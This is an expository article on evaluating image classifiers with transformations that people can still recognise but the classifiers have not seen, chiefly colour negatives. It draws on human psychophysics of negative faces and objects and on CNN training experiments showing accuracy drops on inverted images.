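# Unseen but recognisable image transformations as tests of image classifiers

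## What is being tested, and the terms needed

In the colour negative of a photograph of a red bus, the bus is cyan and the pale sky is nearly black, but most people would still name the bus easily. An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image to one of a set of classes. Researchers test whether it labels both the photograph and the negative "bus" by comparing its labels before and after a transformation, which is a rule that turns one image into another and works in the same way on any image. Colour inversion is about the simplest example. The comparison is informative only if people can still recognise the altered picture and the classifier has not already learned from pictures altered in the same way.

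### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

A classifier has a large number of adjustable values, often many millions. During training, a program gives it labelled images, compares its output with each label, and changes the values slightly so that the right class would score higher next time. After enough rounds, the output matches nearly all the labels, but a large classifier can do this by memorising its training images. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and measure accuracy on those.

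The held-back images usually come from the same collection as the rest, with similar cameras, lighting and framing. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) writes the assumption behind this practice as P_test(X, Y) = P_train(X, Y), where X is an image, Y is its label, and P is how often each pairing occurs, but adds that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) argues that decades of attention to the score on held-back images have produced classifiers that do very well on those images but poorly when the appearance of the images changes.

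In statistics, a covariate is an input to a model, and a covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves P(Y|X), the correct label given the image, unchanged. For example, replacing every photograph in a test set with its negative would change the images entirely, but a picture of a bus would still be a picture of a bus. Accuracy can still fall. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that classifiers often learn features that merely accompany the label in the training data. If nearly all the buses in training were red, a classifier could recognise them by colour about as well as by shape, but colour would no longer work on the negatives, where red buses appear cyan.

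This definition is hard to apply to negatives if the training set contains none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the training distribution then leaves P(Y|X) for a negative undetermined, because a conditional probability has a definite value only where the distribution puts some weight. For example, one rule could label a bus-shaped object a bus in any colours, while another labels it a bus unless light and dark are swapped, in which case it labels it a teapot. Both rules fit a training set of ordinary photographs perfectly. The second is unreasonable, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the data, and in these tests it comes from people.

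### Recognisable and unseen

An altered image is recognisable if, under stated viewing conditions, people still assign it to its original class at a rate well above chance. With 16 classes to choose from, chance is 6.25%. Viewing conditions matter because someone who can't recognise a picture after seeing it for a fifth of a second may recognise it easily after two or three seconds.

A test image must stay recognisable, because otherwise there is no right answer to expect from the classifier. If a picture of a bus is blurred to an even grey, a classifier that outputs "teapot" has made no meaningful mistake, and one that outputs "bus" has either guessed well or used some trace that no person can see. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into an engineering requirement that a change which doesn't affect human decisions should not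 affect the machine's either. They estimated how much change people tolerate from experiments with about 2,000 participants. For artificial frost, a classifier's accuracy should not drop for any change up to 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no visible harm and larger values mean worse image quality. They also required the classifier to keep the label it gave before the change, whether or not that label was correct; for frost, this applies up to 0.91.

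Frost is a distortion, a transformation that removes or obscures part of the image and is usually applied at several strengths. How recognisable the image remains always depends on how much is removed or obscured.

Hu and colleagues used fairly ordinary changes such as brightness, blur and JPEG compression. A classifier may well have been trained on images with such changes, so a good score could mean either that it learned what a bus looks like in a way that survives the change, or that it learned what blurred buses look like. Because the score is consistent with both, the alteration also has to be unseen, meaning absent or nearly absent from the images and augmentations on which developers trained the classifier. Augmentations are altered copies of training images that developers make and give the original label.

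Training a classifier on a distortion can make it look much more capable than it is. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images with one kind of visual noise, and it beat people on that noise. But when they trained a network on black-and-white speckle and tested it on a different noise that looks much the same to people, it performed at chance. They illustrate the ability one would like to measure with a carnival, where someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise the things behind it.

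"Unseen" has to describe the kind of alteration rather than the individual image. Spratling points out that every image outside the training set is strictly out-of-distribution (OOD) for the classifier, so any line between familiar and unfamiliar data is somewhat arbitrary. Whether a transformation is unseen also depends on the training set, so the same transformation can stop being unseen when the training set changes. Datasets of hundreds of millions of web images already contain plenty of blur and noise, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a set of deliberately bizarre distortions in *LAION-C*.

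A useful transformation must be both unseen and recognisable, and fairly few are. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since random static is unseen and a slightly cropped photograph is recognisable.

Engineers would call such an image a corner case, but they disagree on what the term means. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, records two usages: inputs that make the system misbehave, and rare combinations of input values. It adopts the first, which is awkward for testing because no system could then pass a corner case. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an input, with its label, whose probability under the training data is close to zero. They call it "co-variate" if the image is improbable but the label is familiar, and semantic if the object itself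 is new. For a system trained only in clear weather, a foggy street is a co-variate corner case, and a negative image of a bus would be too. Under their definition, a foggy street is no longer a corner case once the training set includes foggy images, real or augmented.

In testing, a corner case is best understood as a rare but valid input on which a correct system should still give the right answer. Near-zero probability is not enough to make an input a corner case, since static also has near-zero probability.

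### The negative and its colour variants

A digital image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, and the negative replaces every value x with

x* = 1 − x

*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, and was the first study to test classifiers on negatives in this way. A red pixel from the side of the bus, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), becomes cyan, (0.1, 0.8, 0.9). A white pixel, (1, 1, 1), becomes black.

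The change is large in every channel (0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 for the red pixel), but it loses no information, because inverting twice gives back the original. If two neighbouring pixels have values a and b, their difference goes from a − b to (1 − a) − (1 − b) = −(a − b). Every edge therefore keeps its position and strength, with its light and dark sides swapped, so people can still follow the outlines.

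Two other colour changes are easy to confuse with the negative. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) used HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the three channel numbers. They shifted hue and saturation and left value unchanged. An opponent-colour swap, which Geirhos and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments, reverses colours along two axes modelled on the eye's colour signals, roughly red against green and blue against yellow, and leaves luminance unchanged. They multiplied the two colour channels by −1 after measuring the light their monitor emitted, so the resulting pixel values depend on the screen.

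| Transformation | Bus red (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | Dark red (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | White (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (0.1, 0.8, 0.9), cyan | (0.6, 0.9, 0.9), pale cyan | black |
| Hue shift, half a turn | (0.1, 0.8, 0.9), cyan | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4), dark cyan | white |
| Hue shift, a third of a turn | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), green | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1), dark green | white |
| Opponent-colour swap | blue-green of equal luminance | dark blue-green of equal luminance | white |

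The negative and the half-turn hue shift turn the bus red into exactly the same colour, but they give different results for the dark red and the white. Only the negative turns dark into light, so only it reverses shading and shadows. A classifier that fails on negatives but copes with hue shifts probably has trouble with reversed lightness rather than with odd colours. The comparison is imperfect because HSV value is a poor measure of brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have value 1, yet yellow looks far lighter. The opponent-colour swap avoids this problem but needs a calibrated screen.

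None of these transformations is guaranteed to preserve the label. Whether one is a fair test depends on the classes as much as on the transformation. The negative of a white swan looks like a black swan, so if the task is to tell the two apart, a classifier that answers "black swan" is arguably right. Inversion has then changed P(Y|X), so the test no longer involves a covariate shift. Hosseini and colleagues used handwritten digits, traffic signs and ten broad kinds of object, and considered these classes distinct enough to survive inversion. They warned that this may not hold for a dataset like ImageNet, which has many closely related classes (over a hundred of its 1,000 are breeds of dog).

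### Related tests that ask something else

Researchers usually use "adversarial examples" to mean images altered by tiny perturbations. Given a classifier F and an image x, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). A person can barely see the difference between the two images, and the attacker has to compute a new δ for each image. Converting an image to its negative, by contrast, makes an obvious change and uses the same fixed rule for every image.

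Hosseini and colleagues proposed the term semantic adversarial example for an altered image that people still see as showing the same object but the classifier gets wrong, however large the change in pixels. Hosseini and Poovendran later wrote this as two conditions, Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where x is the original image, x* is the altered one, Ω is human vision and F is the classifier. The term therefore applies to an image together with a particular classifier, and a negative that the classifier labels correctly does not qualify. The definition does not require the alteration to be unseen. A computer cannot evaluate Ω, and in their search Hosseini and Poovendran replaced the human condition with the requirement that HSV value stay fixed. This assumes that people will still recognise the object if HSV value is unchanged, which needs to be checked with human participants. *SCOOTER*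 (2025), a framework for evaluating such images with human participants, tested this attack with volunteers recruited online and prescreened for colour blindness.

Natural shifts are more similar to image transformations. A new camera, a different country or nightfall can change P(X) while the categories stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses nightfall as an example. Natural shifts have the advantage that deployed systems actually face them. But night-time photographs differ from daytime ones in content as well as appearance, with fewer pedestrians and more headlights, so it is hard to tell which difference caused an error. With a transformation, each altered image can be compared with its original, so any drop in accuracy comes from the transformation itself. The disadvantage is that transformed images can be unrealistic, since real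 streets never look like photographic negatives.

A separate line of work, confusingly named OOD detection, tests whether a system can flag an input that belongs to none of its classes. A classifier that knows only vehicles should flag a photograph of a giraffe but not a negative of a bus, because bus is one of its classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) makes the same point with a blurry image of a dog, which should still count as a dog. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing detectors rely so heavily on changes of appearance that they easily reject altered images of classes they know. In a car, refusing to answer may well be safer than answering wrongly, but it still counts as a miss on the test described here.

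### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

Accuracy is a count of errors and carries no information about which images they fall on. A person and a classifier could each get 95% of a set of negatives right and stumble on entirely different pictures, which would be a reason to doubt that they recognise objects in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, to measure this. They called the result error consistency:

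κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated observers with accuracies p and q would agree by chance, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two observers at 95% accuracy, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so 90.5% agreement is no more than chance would produce. If the two agree on 93% of the images, κ = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26.

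A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, 1 means errors on exactly the same images, and a negative value means that the observers tend to fail on different images. Each observer gets 50 of the 1,000 images wrong, and agreement on 930 implies that they share 15 of those errors. Chance would give 2.5, so the value of 0.26 here corresponds to six times as many shared errors as chance would produce.

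Two observers can have high consistency and still work differently, because different methods can fail on the same images. Low consistency can also mislead when the observers' accuracies differ. Suppose a person scores 95% and a classifier 60%. Even if the classifier fails on every image that the person fails on, the two disagree on 35% of the images, so observed agreement cannot exceed 0.65. Expected agreement is 0.59, so κ cannot exceed about 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes earlier reports of low consistency between people and models at least partly to such differences in accuracy.

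## Human experiments on which altered images stay recognisable

Since about 1970, psychologists have tested how well people recognise photographic negatives, mostly of faces. The results depend heavily on what the picture shows. People often cannot tell whose face is in a negative, but they have little trouble recognising a chair.

### What a negative keeps and what it reverses

Inversion leaves every edge in place, so an object's outline, its corners and the arrangement of its parts survive. In *Effective signaling of surface boundaries by L-vertices*, Vessel, Biederman and colleagues describe corners, where two contours end together, as the strongest constraint on inferring shape from an image, because they are reliable evidence that a surface stops there. Points of equal brightness also stay equal, so a map of the picture's lines of constant brightness would look the same before and after.

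Swapping light and dark disturbs shading, the gradual change in brightness across a curved surface from which people judge its shape. A ball lit from above is brightest near the top, but in the negative it is brightest near the bottom, like a ball lit from below or a hollow lit from above. The swap also disturbs pigmentation, which is how light or dark the surface itself is, so dark eyebrows on pale skin become pale eyebrows on dark skin.

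Reversing the contrast also makes a mostly light picture mostly dark, which might make it harder to see for reasons unrelated to recognition. Liu and colleagues tested this in 1999 with face negatives that had the same average luminance as the originals. *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal* (Vuong, Peissig and colleagues, 2005) reports that they got similar results.

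This suggests that negatives should have little effect on people's ability to tell a bus from a teapot, because outline and parts are enough. They should make faces harder to tell apart, because faces all have much the same parts in much the same places, so people rely more on shading and pigmentation. The same should hold for breeds of dog that differ mainly in their coats.

### Faces in negative

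Galper showed in 1970 that people find faces harder to recognise in negative, and Phillips reported a similar disruption in 1972. Thoma, Ward and de Fockert note in *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* (2016) that researchers have since found the effect consistently in several kinds of task. White found in 2001 that people matched expressions as well in negative as in positive but did worse at matching identities, so Galper's view that people could not read the expressions of negative faces now looks wrong.

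In *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009) tested how well people recognise altered faces, using 24 monochrome photographs of celebrities. They split 15 people into three groups of five, and each group tried to name the faces in one altered version. Everyone then saw the normal photographs, so that the researchers could count only the celebrities each participant knew. People named 54% of these familiar faces from full negatives. This score was poor but far above chance, which was close to zero because participants had no list of names to guess from.

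Researchers disagree about whether reversing luminance makes faces harder to recognise because it disrupts shading or because it disrupts pigmentation. In 1996 Kemp and colleagues reversed the luminance of colour photographs while keeping the hues, and people recognised the faces less well. Reversing the hues while keeping the luminance did not have this effect. They attributed the difference to shading, because people judge shape from luminance and not from hue. Vuong and colleagues object that pigmentation also affects luminance, which is why dark eyebrows look dark in a black-and-white photograph, so reversing luminance disrupts both.

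Bruce and Langton (1994) removed the pigmentation from familiar faces by rendering them from three-dimensional head models with plain surfaces, and people recognised them equally well in positive and negative. According to Sormaz et al. (2013), Russell, Sinha and colleagues built on such findings to make a broader claim, that pigmentation carries so much information about identity that any change which disrupts it, rather than shape, will harm recognition. But when Vuong and colleagues tested the same unfamiliar faces with and without pigmentation, negatives hurt performance in both cases, though more with pigmentation. Shading therefore seems to matter too, at least for unfamiliar faces.

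Gilad and colleagues traced most of the loss to the region around the eyes. Under nearly all lighting, this region is darker than the forehead and cheeks, and a negative reverses that pattern. When they restored only the eye region in negatives, making "contrast chimeras", people named 92% of the familiar faces. People who saw only the normal eyes on a blank head silhouette named 13%, so the eyes alone cannot explain the improvement. Restoring the mouth instead made no significant difference (71% against 67%, in a separate group of nine people).

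Most of the skin in a chimera still has reversed shading and pigmentation, so these reversals can't explain the whole loss of recognition, although Gilad and colleagues accept that both may contribute. Their groups of participants were small, but their explanation also fits an odd result from Liu and colleagues, who found that faces lit from below are easier to recognise in negative. Lighting from below makes the eye region lighter than its surroundings, and reversing the contrast makes it darker again.

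The result on hue is the most useful for testing classifiers. At least with faces, people tolerate strange colours but struggle with reversed lightness, so they should find an image with its opponent colours swapped easier to recognise than a negative. A classifier that recognises the swapped image but not the negative follows the same pattern.

### Whether other objects suffer

In 1997 Subramaniam and Biederman showed people two pictures in succession and asked whether they matched. People did worse with faces, but not with chairs, when one picture was a photographic positive and the other a negative.

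Chairs differ from faces in many ways, including how much individual examples resemble each other. Vuong and colleagues therefore used Greebles, invented objects that, like faces, all have the same layout of parts. They tested 20 people on faces and 20 on Greebles, with and without pigmentation, and asked whether two images showed the same individual. Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds and each Greeble for 250, followed by a jumbled pattern to cut off further processing. The table gives the share of correct answers when the two images did show the same individual.

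| Images | Same polarity | One positive, one negative |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with pigmentation | 90% | 68% |
| Faces without pigmentation | 92% | 76% |
| Greebles with pigmentation | 94% | 83% |
| Greebles without pigmentation | 94% | 91% |

The table somewhat overstates the loss for pigmented Greebles. When the two Greebles were different individuals, people were more accurate with mixed polarity (75% against 66%), so the change of polarity probably made them more likely to answer "different". After Vuong and colleagues allowed for this, the loss was still significant for pigmented Greebles but not for plain ones, although people still took longer to answer when plain Greebles had mixed polarity.

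Other results conflict. Nederhouser and colleagues found that contrast reversal had no effect on recognition of smooth invented "blobs", with or without pigmentation, even after long practice. Vuong and colleagues doubt that the practice made anyone a true expert. A conference poster by Preissig, Vuong and colleagues (2003), *Recognition of familiar objects is impaired by contrast reversal*, reported that reversal also impaired recognition of familiar objects. Thoma and colleagues read the literature as showing little or no effect outside faces. Webb (2021), in the review *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces*, considers the question open.

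A newer experiment supports a difference of degree. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell a human face from a monkey face, and a camel from an elephant. They rendered everything in grey without surface texture and varied the pose, size and background. Inversion impaired people's performance more on the faces than on the animals. Marmosets also did worse on negative faces. The task required only a choice between two species, so the difficulty with faces extends beyond telling individuals apart.

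Ordinary objects are probably almost as recognisable in negative, unless people must tell similar kinds apart by their markings. This exception fits the warning by Hosseini and colleagues about closely related classes. The evidence is rather indirect, because most of these experiments used grey pictures of isolated objects and asked people to match or sort them. Apart from a ten-person test with traffic signs, the conclusion that people can name everyday things in colour negatives is largely inferred from such tasks. The inference seems reasonable, because matching a positive image of a Greeble to a negative of a similar one after a quarter of a second is much harder than naming a bus without time pressure.

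### Negatives need more contrast

Recognition also depends on how clearly the negative appears. Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They showed 12 grey photographs per second, and every eighth one was a face, so faces appeared 1.5 times per second. A brain signal repeating at that rate meant that the brain was distinguishing faces from the animals, plants, buildings and other objects in the other photographs. A signal repeating 12 times per second reflected the response to images of any kind.

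The researchers varied contrast in 14 steps by blending each photograph with plain grey, with 100% being the unblended photograph. Fifteen people saw normal images and 15 others saw negatives. With normal images, the face response appeared at 5.1% contrast and reached its full level at 22.6%. With negatives, it appeared at 10.8% and reached that level only at 69%. The general response also appeared at a slightly higher contrast for negatives (3.5% against 1.7%), but reached its full level at 47.6% for both.

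The 69% figure may be unreliable. In separate runs at full contrast, the people in the negative group had a face response 47% weaker for negatives than for normal images, which seems inconsistent with negatives ever reaching the full level. A response counted as reaching the full level if the average for full-contrast normal images fell within the margin of error, and with 15 people that margin is probably wide. The higher starting point and the weaker response at full contrast are firmer evidence.

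Participants also did not name the images. They watched two bars beside the images and pressed a key when both turned red. The experiment therefore measures how readily the brain separates faces from other things at a glance, and someone with several seconds to look could do much better. Still, a negative that people can name at full contrast may become unrecognisable if a tester also adds fog or dims it, so each combination of changes needs to be checked with people.

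How quickly people notice an image is a poor measure of whether they can recognise it. Webb describes experiments in which faces shown in negative seemed higher in contrast than normal ones, or became visible sooner, even though people recognise them less well. She suggests that the larger dark areas make the negatives stand out.

### A scale of difficulty based on people

"Above chance" is too coarse to describe how recognisable an image is, because it covers both someone who names 54% of negative faces and someone who names 95% of negative buses. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose a scale that measures how far an alteration lowers people's accuracy. The scale uses existing laboratory data in which people sorted images into 16 classes.

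They first convert each accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

Accuracies on clear images crowd together just below 100%, and the logit spreads them out. A fall from 99% to 94% means six times as many errors, while a fall from 54% to 49% means hardly more than before, and the logit treats the first as much the larger change. The score is then an effect size called Glass's delta:

Δ = (mean logit on altered images − mean logit on unaltered images) / standard deviation of the logits on unaltered images

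Suppose people score 95% on the original images and 80% on the altered versions, and the standard deviation of scores on clear images is 0.5 in logits. The logits of the two scores are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. The difference is about −1.56, and dividing by 0.5 gives −3.1, so the altered score is about three standard deviations lower.

Xu and colleagues calculated this score for 65 conditions, each a single distortion at one strength. Their 28 reference scores on undistorted images had a mean logit of 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and a standard deviation of 0.28. With that smaller deviation, the fall from 95% to 80% would score −5.6 instead of −3.1. A score therefore means little without its reference data, and a cut-off from one laboratory may not suit another.

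The scale makes very different distortions comparable. For example, a blurred image and a high-pass filtered one, which keeps only fine detail, can look nothing alike but be about equally hard for people to recognise. Xu and colleagues fitted overlapping bell curves to all the scores and found that four groups described them best. They named these reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD, in order of increasing difficulty. The extreme group consists of the conditions in which people performed at chance. People were significantly above chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. The other 11 included the heaviest blur and a contrast of 1%.

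This gives a minimum standard for "recognisable", which excludes anything in the extreme group. The standard is too lenient to use alone. With 1,000 answers, a score of 8% would be significantly above the chance level of 6.25%, even though 92% of the answers would be wrong.

A stricter tester could accept only the reference and near-OOD groups. People tend to fail on the same near-OOD images, so their errors in that group come mostly from a few hard pictures, whereas errors in the far-OOD group depend more on the viewer. A group with a high average score can still contain images that nobody can name, and testers should remove these.

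Sketches were among only seven conditions in which people did not do significantly worse than on undistorted images. This fits the idea that outlines are enough for recognising everyday objects, but with few participants per condition, it does not prove that sketches are as easy as photographs. Outlines work less well for faces. Gilad and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised 47% of faces from contour-only drawings and 90% from photographs.

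None of the 65 conditions is a negative or a false-colour image, so nobody yet knows where these fall on the scale. A simple way to find out would be to have people sort such images into the same 16 classes. An accuracy of 80% on negatives, for example, would give a score of (1.39 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −2.7, against Xu and colleagues' reference data.

Xu and colleagues also used the scale to compare people's errors with those of 31 models of three types. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) pass small filters across an image, vision transformers cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another, and vision-language models learn from images and text together. The measure combined error consistency with how often a model and a person chose the same wrong label, relative to the agreement between people. CNNs' errors were closer to people's than vision transformers' were on near-OOD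 images, but further from them on far-OOD images. Vision-language models ranked high on both. The paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and transformers, but its abstract and statistical tests support the order given here.

A comparison at a single level of difficulty could therefore favour either CNNs or transformers, depending on the level. The models also differed in their training, so architecture may not explain the ranking. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

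### Recognisable does not mean unaltered

Some studies ask people whether an image looks altered, which is a different question from whether they can still recognise what it shows. *SCOOTER* defines a successful attack using a separate condition for each. The label that people most often choose must be the same before and after the change, and people must rate the altered images as about as real as untouched ones, with a gap of at most 0.2 on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

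The experiments measured only the second condition. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one of six attacks. Three attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models, which generate images. Real images averaged 0.92 and altered ones −1.06 in the test of Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, which shifts hue and saturation. Images altered by the other two colour attacks scored about −1.7. All six attacks failed the test. Even the least noticeable, a diffusion method called AdvPP, left a gap of 1.1 between the ratings of real and altered images.

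Participants noticed the colour changes, but the rating task did not require them to identify what the pictures showed. A green lizard that has been turned purple looks altered but is still obviously a lizard. The ratings therefore do not test Hosseini and Poovendran's assumption that people can still recognise the object after the colour shift.

An altered image can also look entirely real but no longer fit its original label, as might happen if a skilful edit turned a wolf into a husky. ACA, one of the diffusion attacks, produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form, so it is unclear whether people would still give them the original label.

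For a test with negatives, only the label matters, but requiring the most common label to stay the same is a rather weak condition. If 30% of people answered "bus" and the rest scattered their answers over the other classes, "bus" would still be the most common label. Researchers should therefore report how many people chose the original label, as well as which label was most common.

### Whether negatives are new to people

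People have seen negatives before. Older participants may have held film up to the light, and most adults have seen an X-ray. If this experience lets them recognise what a negative shows, it seems unfair to compare them with a classifier that has had none. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, because nobody has a finite, recorded training set. They avoid the problem with a scale that measures difficulty instead of novelty.

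Even if people have had practice with a transformation, they can still decide the right label for an image. If they can see that the picture shows a bus, "bus" is correct. But the stronger claim, that people can handle an unfamiliar transformation without practice and classifiers cannot, holds only if the transformation is new to both.

Seeing film negatives and X-rays probably gives people only weak practice at recognising photographic negatives. Colour film adds an orange cast, and an X-ray records what passes through the body, so it is not the negative of an ordinary photograph. This exposure has not made familiar faces easy to name in negative.

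Experience with normal images may even make negatives harder to recognise. Vuong and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Gauthier and others in which trained Greeble experts were slower than novices to name Greebles in negative. Training had apparently taught the experts to rely on features that negatives disturb.

Newborns, who cannot have learned about negatives from film or X-rays, also respond to polarity. They prefer to look at upright faces rather than upside-down ones, but not when the faces are negatives. Stein, Peelen and Sterzer (2011), in *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, tested for the same pattern in 13 adults. They showed a face to one eye, flashed patterns at the other to keep the face out of awareness, and timed how long the face took to become visible. Upright faces became visible sooner than upside-down ones, but with negatives this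 advantage was much smaller and no longer significant. The experiment tested noticing a face rather than naming anything, but it suggests that people's responses to negatives do not depend only on the images they have seen.

Experimenters can still reduce the role of practice. They can ask participants about their experience with film, show each object only once, give no feedback, and compare the first few answers with later ones. They can also show the altered images before the originals, as Gilad and colleagues did with negatives of faces in a second experiment, so that nobody can recognise a negative from having just seen the original. High accuracy on the first negatives would rule out learning during the experiment, but not learning years earlier. High accuracy on the first images altered by a newly invented transformation would rule out both, which is one advantage of the bizarre distortions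 that Li and colleagues designed for LAION-C.

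## Training experiments with negative images

A researcher who trains a small classifier from scratch chooses every image it learns from. If none of them is a negative, negatives are certainly unseen, which is hard to establish for a classifier trained on pictures from the web. Hosseini and Poovendran (2017) used this method in *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* and reported that accuracy on negatives fell to the level of guessing. The final version, published later that year with further co-authors and a milder title, is the study by Hosseini and colleagues described earlier, and its classifiers did rather better on negatives.

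### How far accuracy fell

Hosseini and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on three sets of ordinary images. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, light on a black background. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, frogs and ships. The German Traffic Signs Recognition Benchmark contains about 52,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Ten people also sorted traffic signs with reference pictures.

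| Test | Ordinary images | Negatives | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), CNN | 99.21% | 34.65% | 10% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), deepest CNN | 84.01% | 47.88% | 10% |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 98.54% | 12.66% | about 2.3% |
| Traffic signs, ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% | about 2.3% |

All three classifiers did better than chance, but the one trained on signs classified only about one in eight negatives correctly. People's error rate on the signs rose from about 1.5% to 2.7%, a large relative increase that hardly matters in practice.

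The reference pictures make the comparison fairer in one way, because the classifier had also learned from labelled examples. But they let people identify a sign by matching it to a picture or ruling out the others, as well as by recognising it. For example, Hosseini and colleagues note that people can match a plain diamond, an upside-down triangle and an octagon with no colour to the right signs because only one sign has each shape. The human result also covers only signs, not the objects in CIFAR-10.

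The deepest network tested still lost 36 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, so extra depth did not remove the problem. Variety of colour within a class may matter more. The loss was smallest on CIFAR-10, where cars, for example, come in black, white and red, so a classifier can't rely on one colour scheme. It was largest on traffic signs, where each class has fixed colours. But three datasets are too few to isolate this cause. The digits don't vary in which part is light and which is dark, yet accuracy fell less on them than on the signs, perhaps because there are fewer digits to confuse and many signs differ only in a small symbol.

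Augmenting the training data with shifted and mirrored copies lowered accuracy on MNIST negatives from 34.65% to 12.38%, barely above guessing. The copies vary the position and orientation of the digits, but all are still light on black. This explains why the augmentation did not help, but not why it lowered accuracy.

In the first version of the study, adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set, did little to improve accuracy on negative images. Accuracy on MNIST negatives stayed below 7% when the adversarial examples changed each pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reached only 16.69% with changes of up to 0.5. Accuracy on sign negatives rose from 4.39% without adversarial training to 13.54% with the largest changes.

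Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new images that included negatives, worked better. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that Hosseini and colleagues could raise accuracy on negatives by giving up some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Why the filters respond differently

The first layer of a CNN consists of small filters, each with a set of weights w that the network learns. A filter multiplies the pixels x in a patch by its weights, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, called the bias. A rectifier then replaces any negative result with 0. On the negative of the same patch, the sum before the rectifier becomes

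w·(1 − x) + b = Σw − w·x + b

where Σw is the sum of the filter's weights. The pixels now count with the opposite sign.

A filter with weights (−1, +1) and no bias detects a change from dark to light. It gives −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 on neighbouring pixels with values 0.2 and 0.9. In the negative, the pixels are 0.8 and 0.1, so the filter gives −0.7, which the rectifier turns into 0. The rectified output of the opposite filter, (+1, −1), changes from 0 to 0.7.

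So the edge still produces a signal, but from a different filter. On ordinary MNIST digits, the first filter responds along the left side of every stroke and the second along the right side. On negatives, the two filters swap sides. Later layers have learned to combine the left side from the first filter with the right side from the second, and they were not trained to treat the two filters alike.

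The background changes too. Most of an MNIST image is black, with pixel values of 0, so a filter outputs only its bias b there. In the negative, the background is white, with pixel values of 1, and the same filter outputs Σw + b. For example, the output of a filter with nine weights of 0.1 and no bias goes from 0 to 0.9 over most of the image.

Changing the background can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when the image is not inverted. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which classifiers trained on ordinary MNIST digits were tested on the same digits with coloured backgrounds. Their accuracy on the coloured versions fell as training went on, so they were becoming more dependent on the black background. Classifiers trained using the rule for changing the background scored above 99%.

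For negatives, however, reversed edges seem to be enough to cause failure. A programmer who rebuilt the network from the first version of the 2017 study tested it on images with pixel values of −x as well as on proper negatives, 1 − x. With −x, the background stays at 0 and only the strokes change. If the white background were the main difficulty, the network should have done better on −x, but it got 13.49% right, against 47.64% for proper negatives. A filter whose weights sum to zero responds identically to both, so the difference must come from filters that also respond to overall brightness. For this network, the Σw that 1 − x adds to a filter's response apparently helped more than it hurt. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison comes from a single trained network and −x contains values that no real image has.

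In one kind of network, reversing the input guarantees failure. Bergman (2018), in *Symmetry constrained machine learning*, considers networks without biases, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so that the negative of x is simply −x. In place of the rectifier they use the function tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Inverting the image then flips the sign of every signal in the network, including the final score of each class, so the class that was most probable becomes the least probable. Every image that the network gets right, it must get wrong in negative. If R is its accuracy on the originals and R′ its accuracy on the negatives, then

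R + R′ ≤ 1

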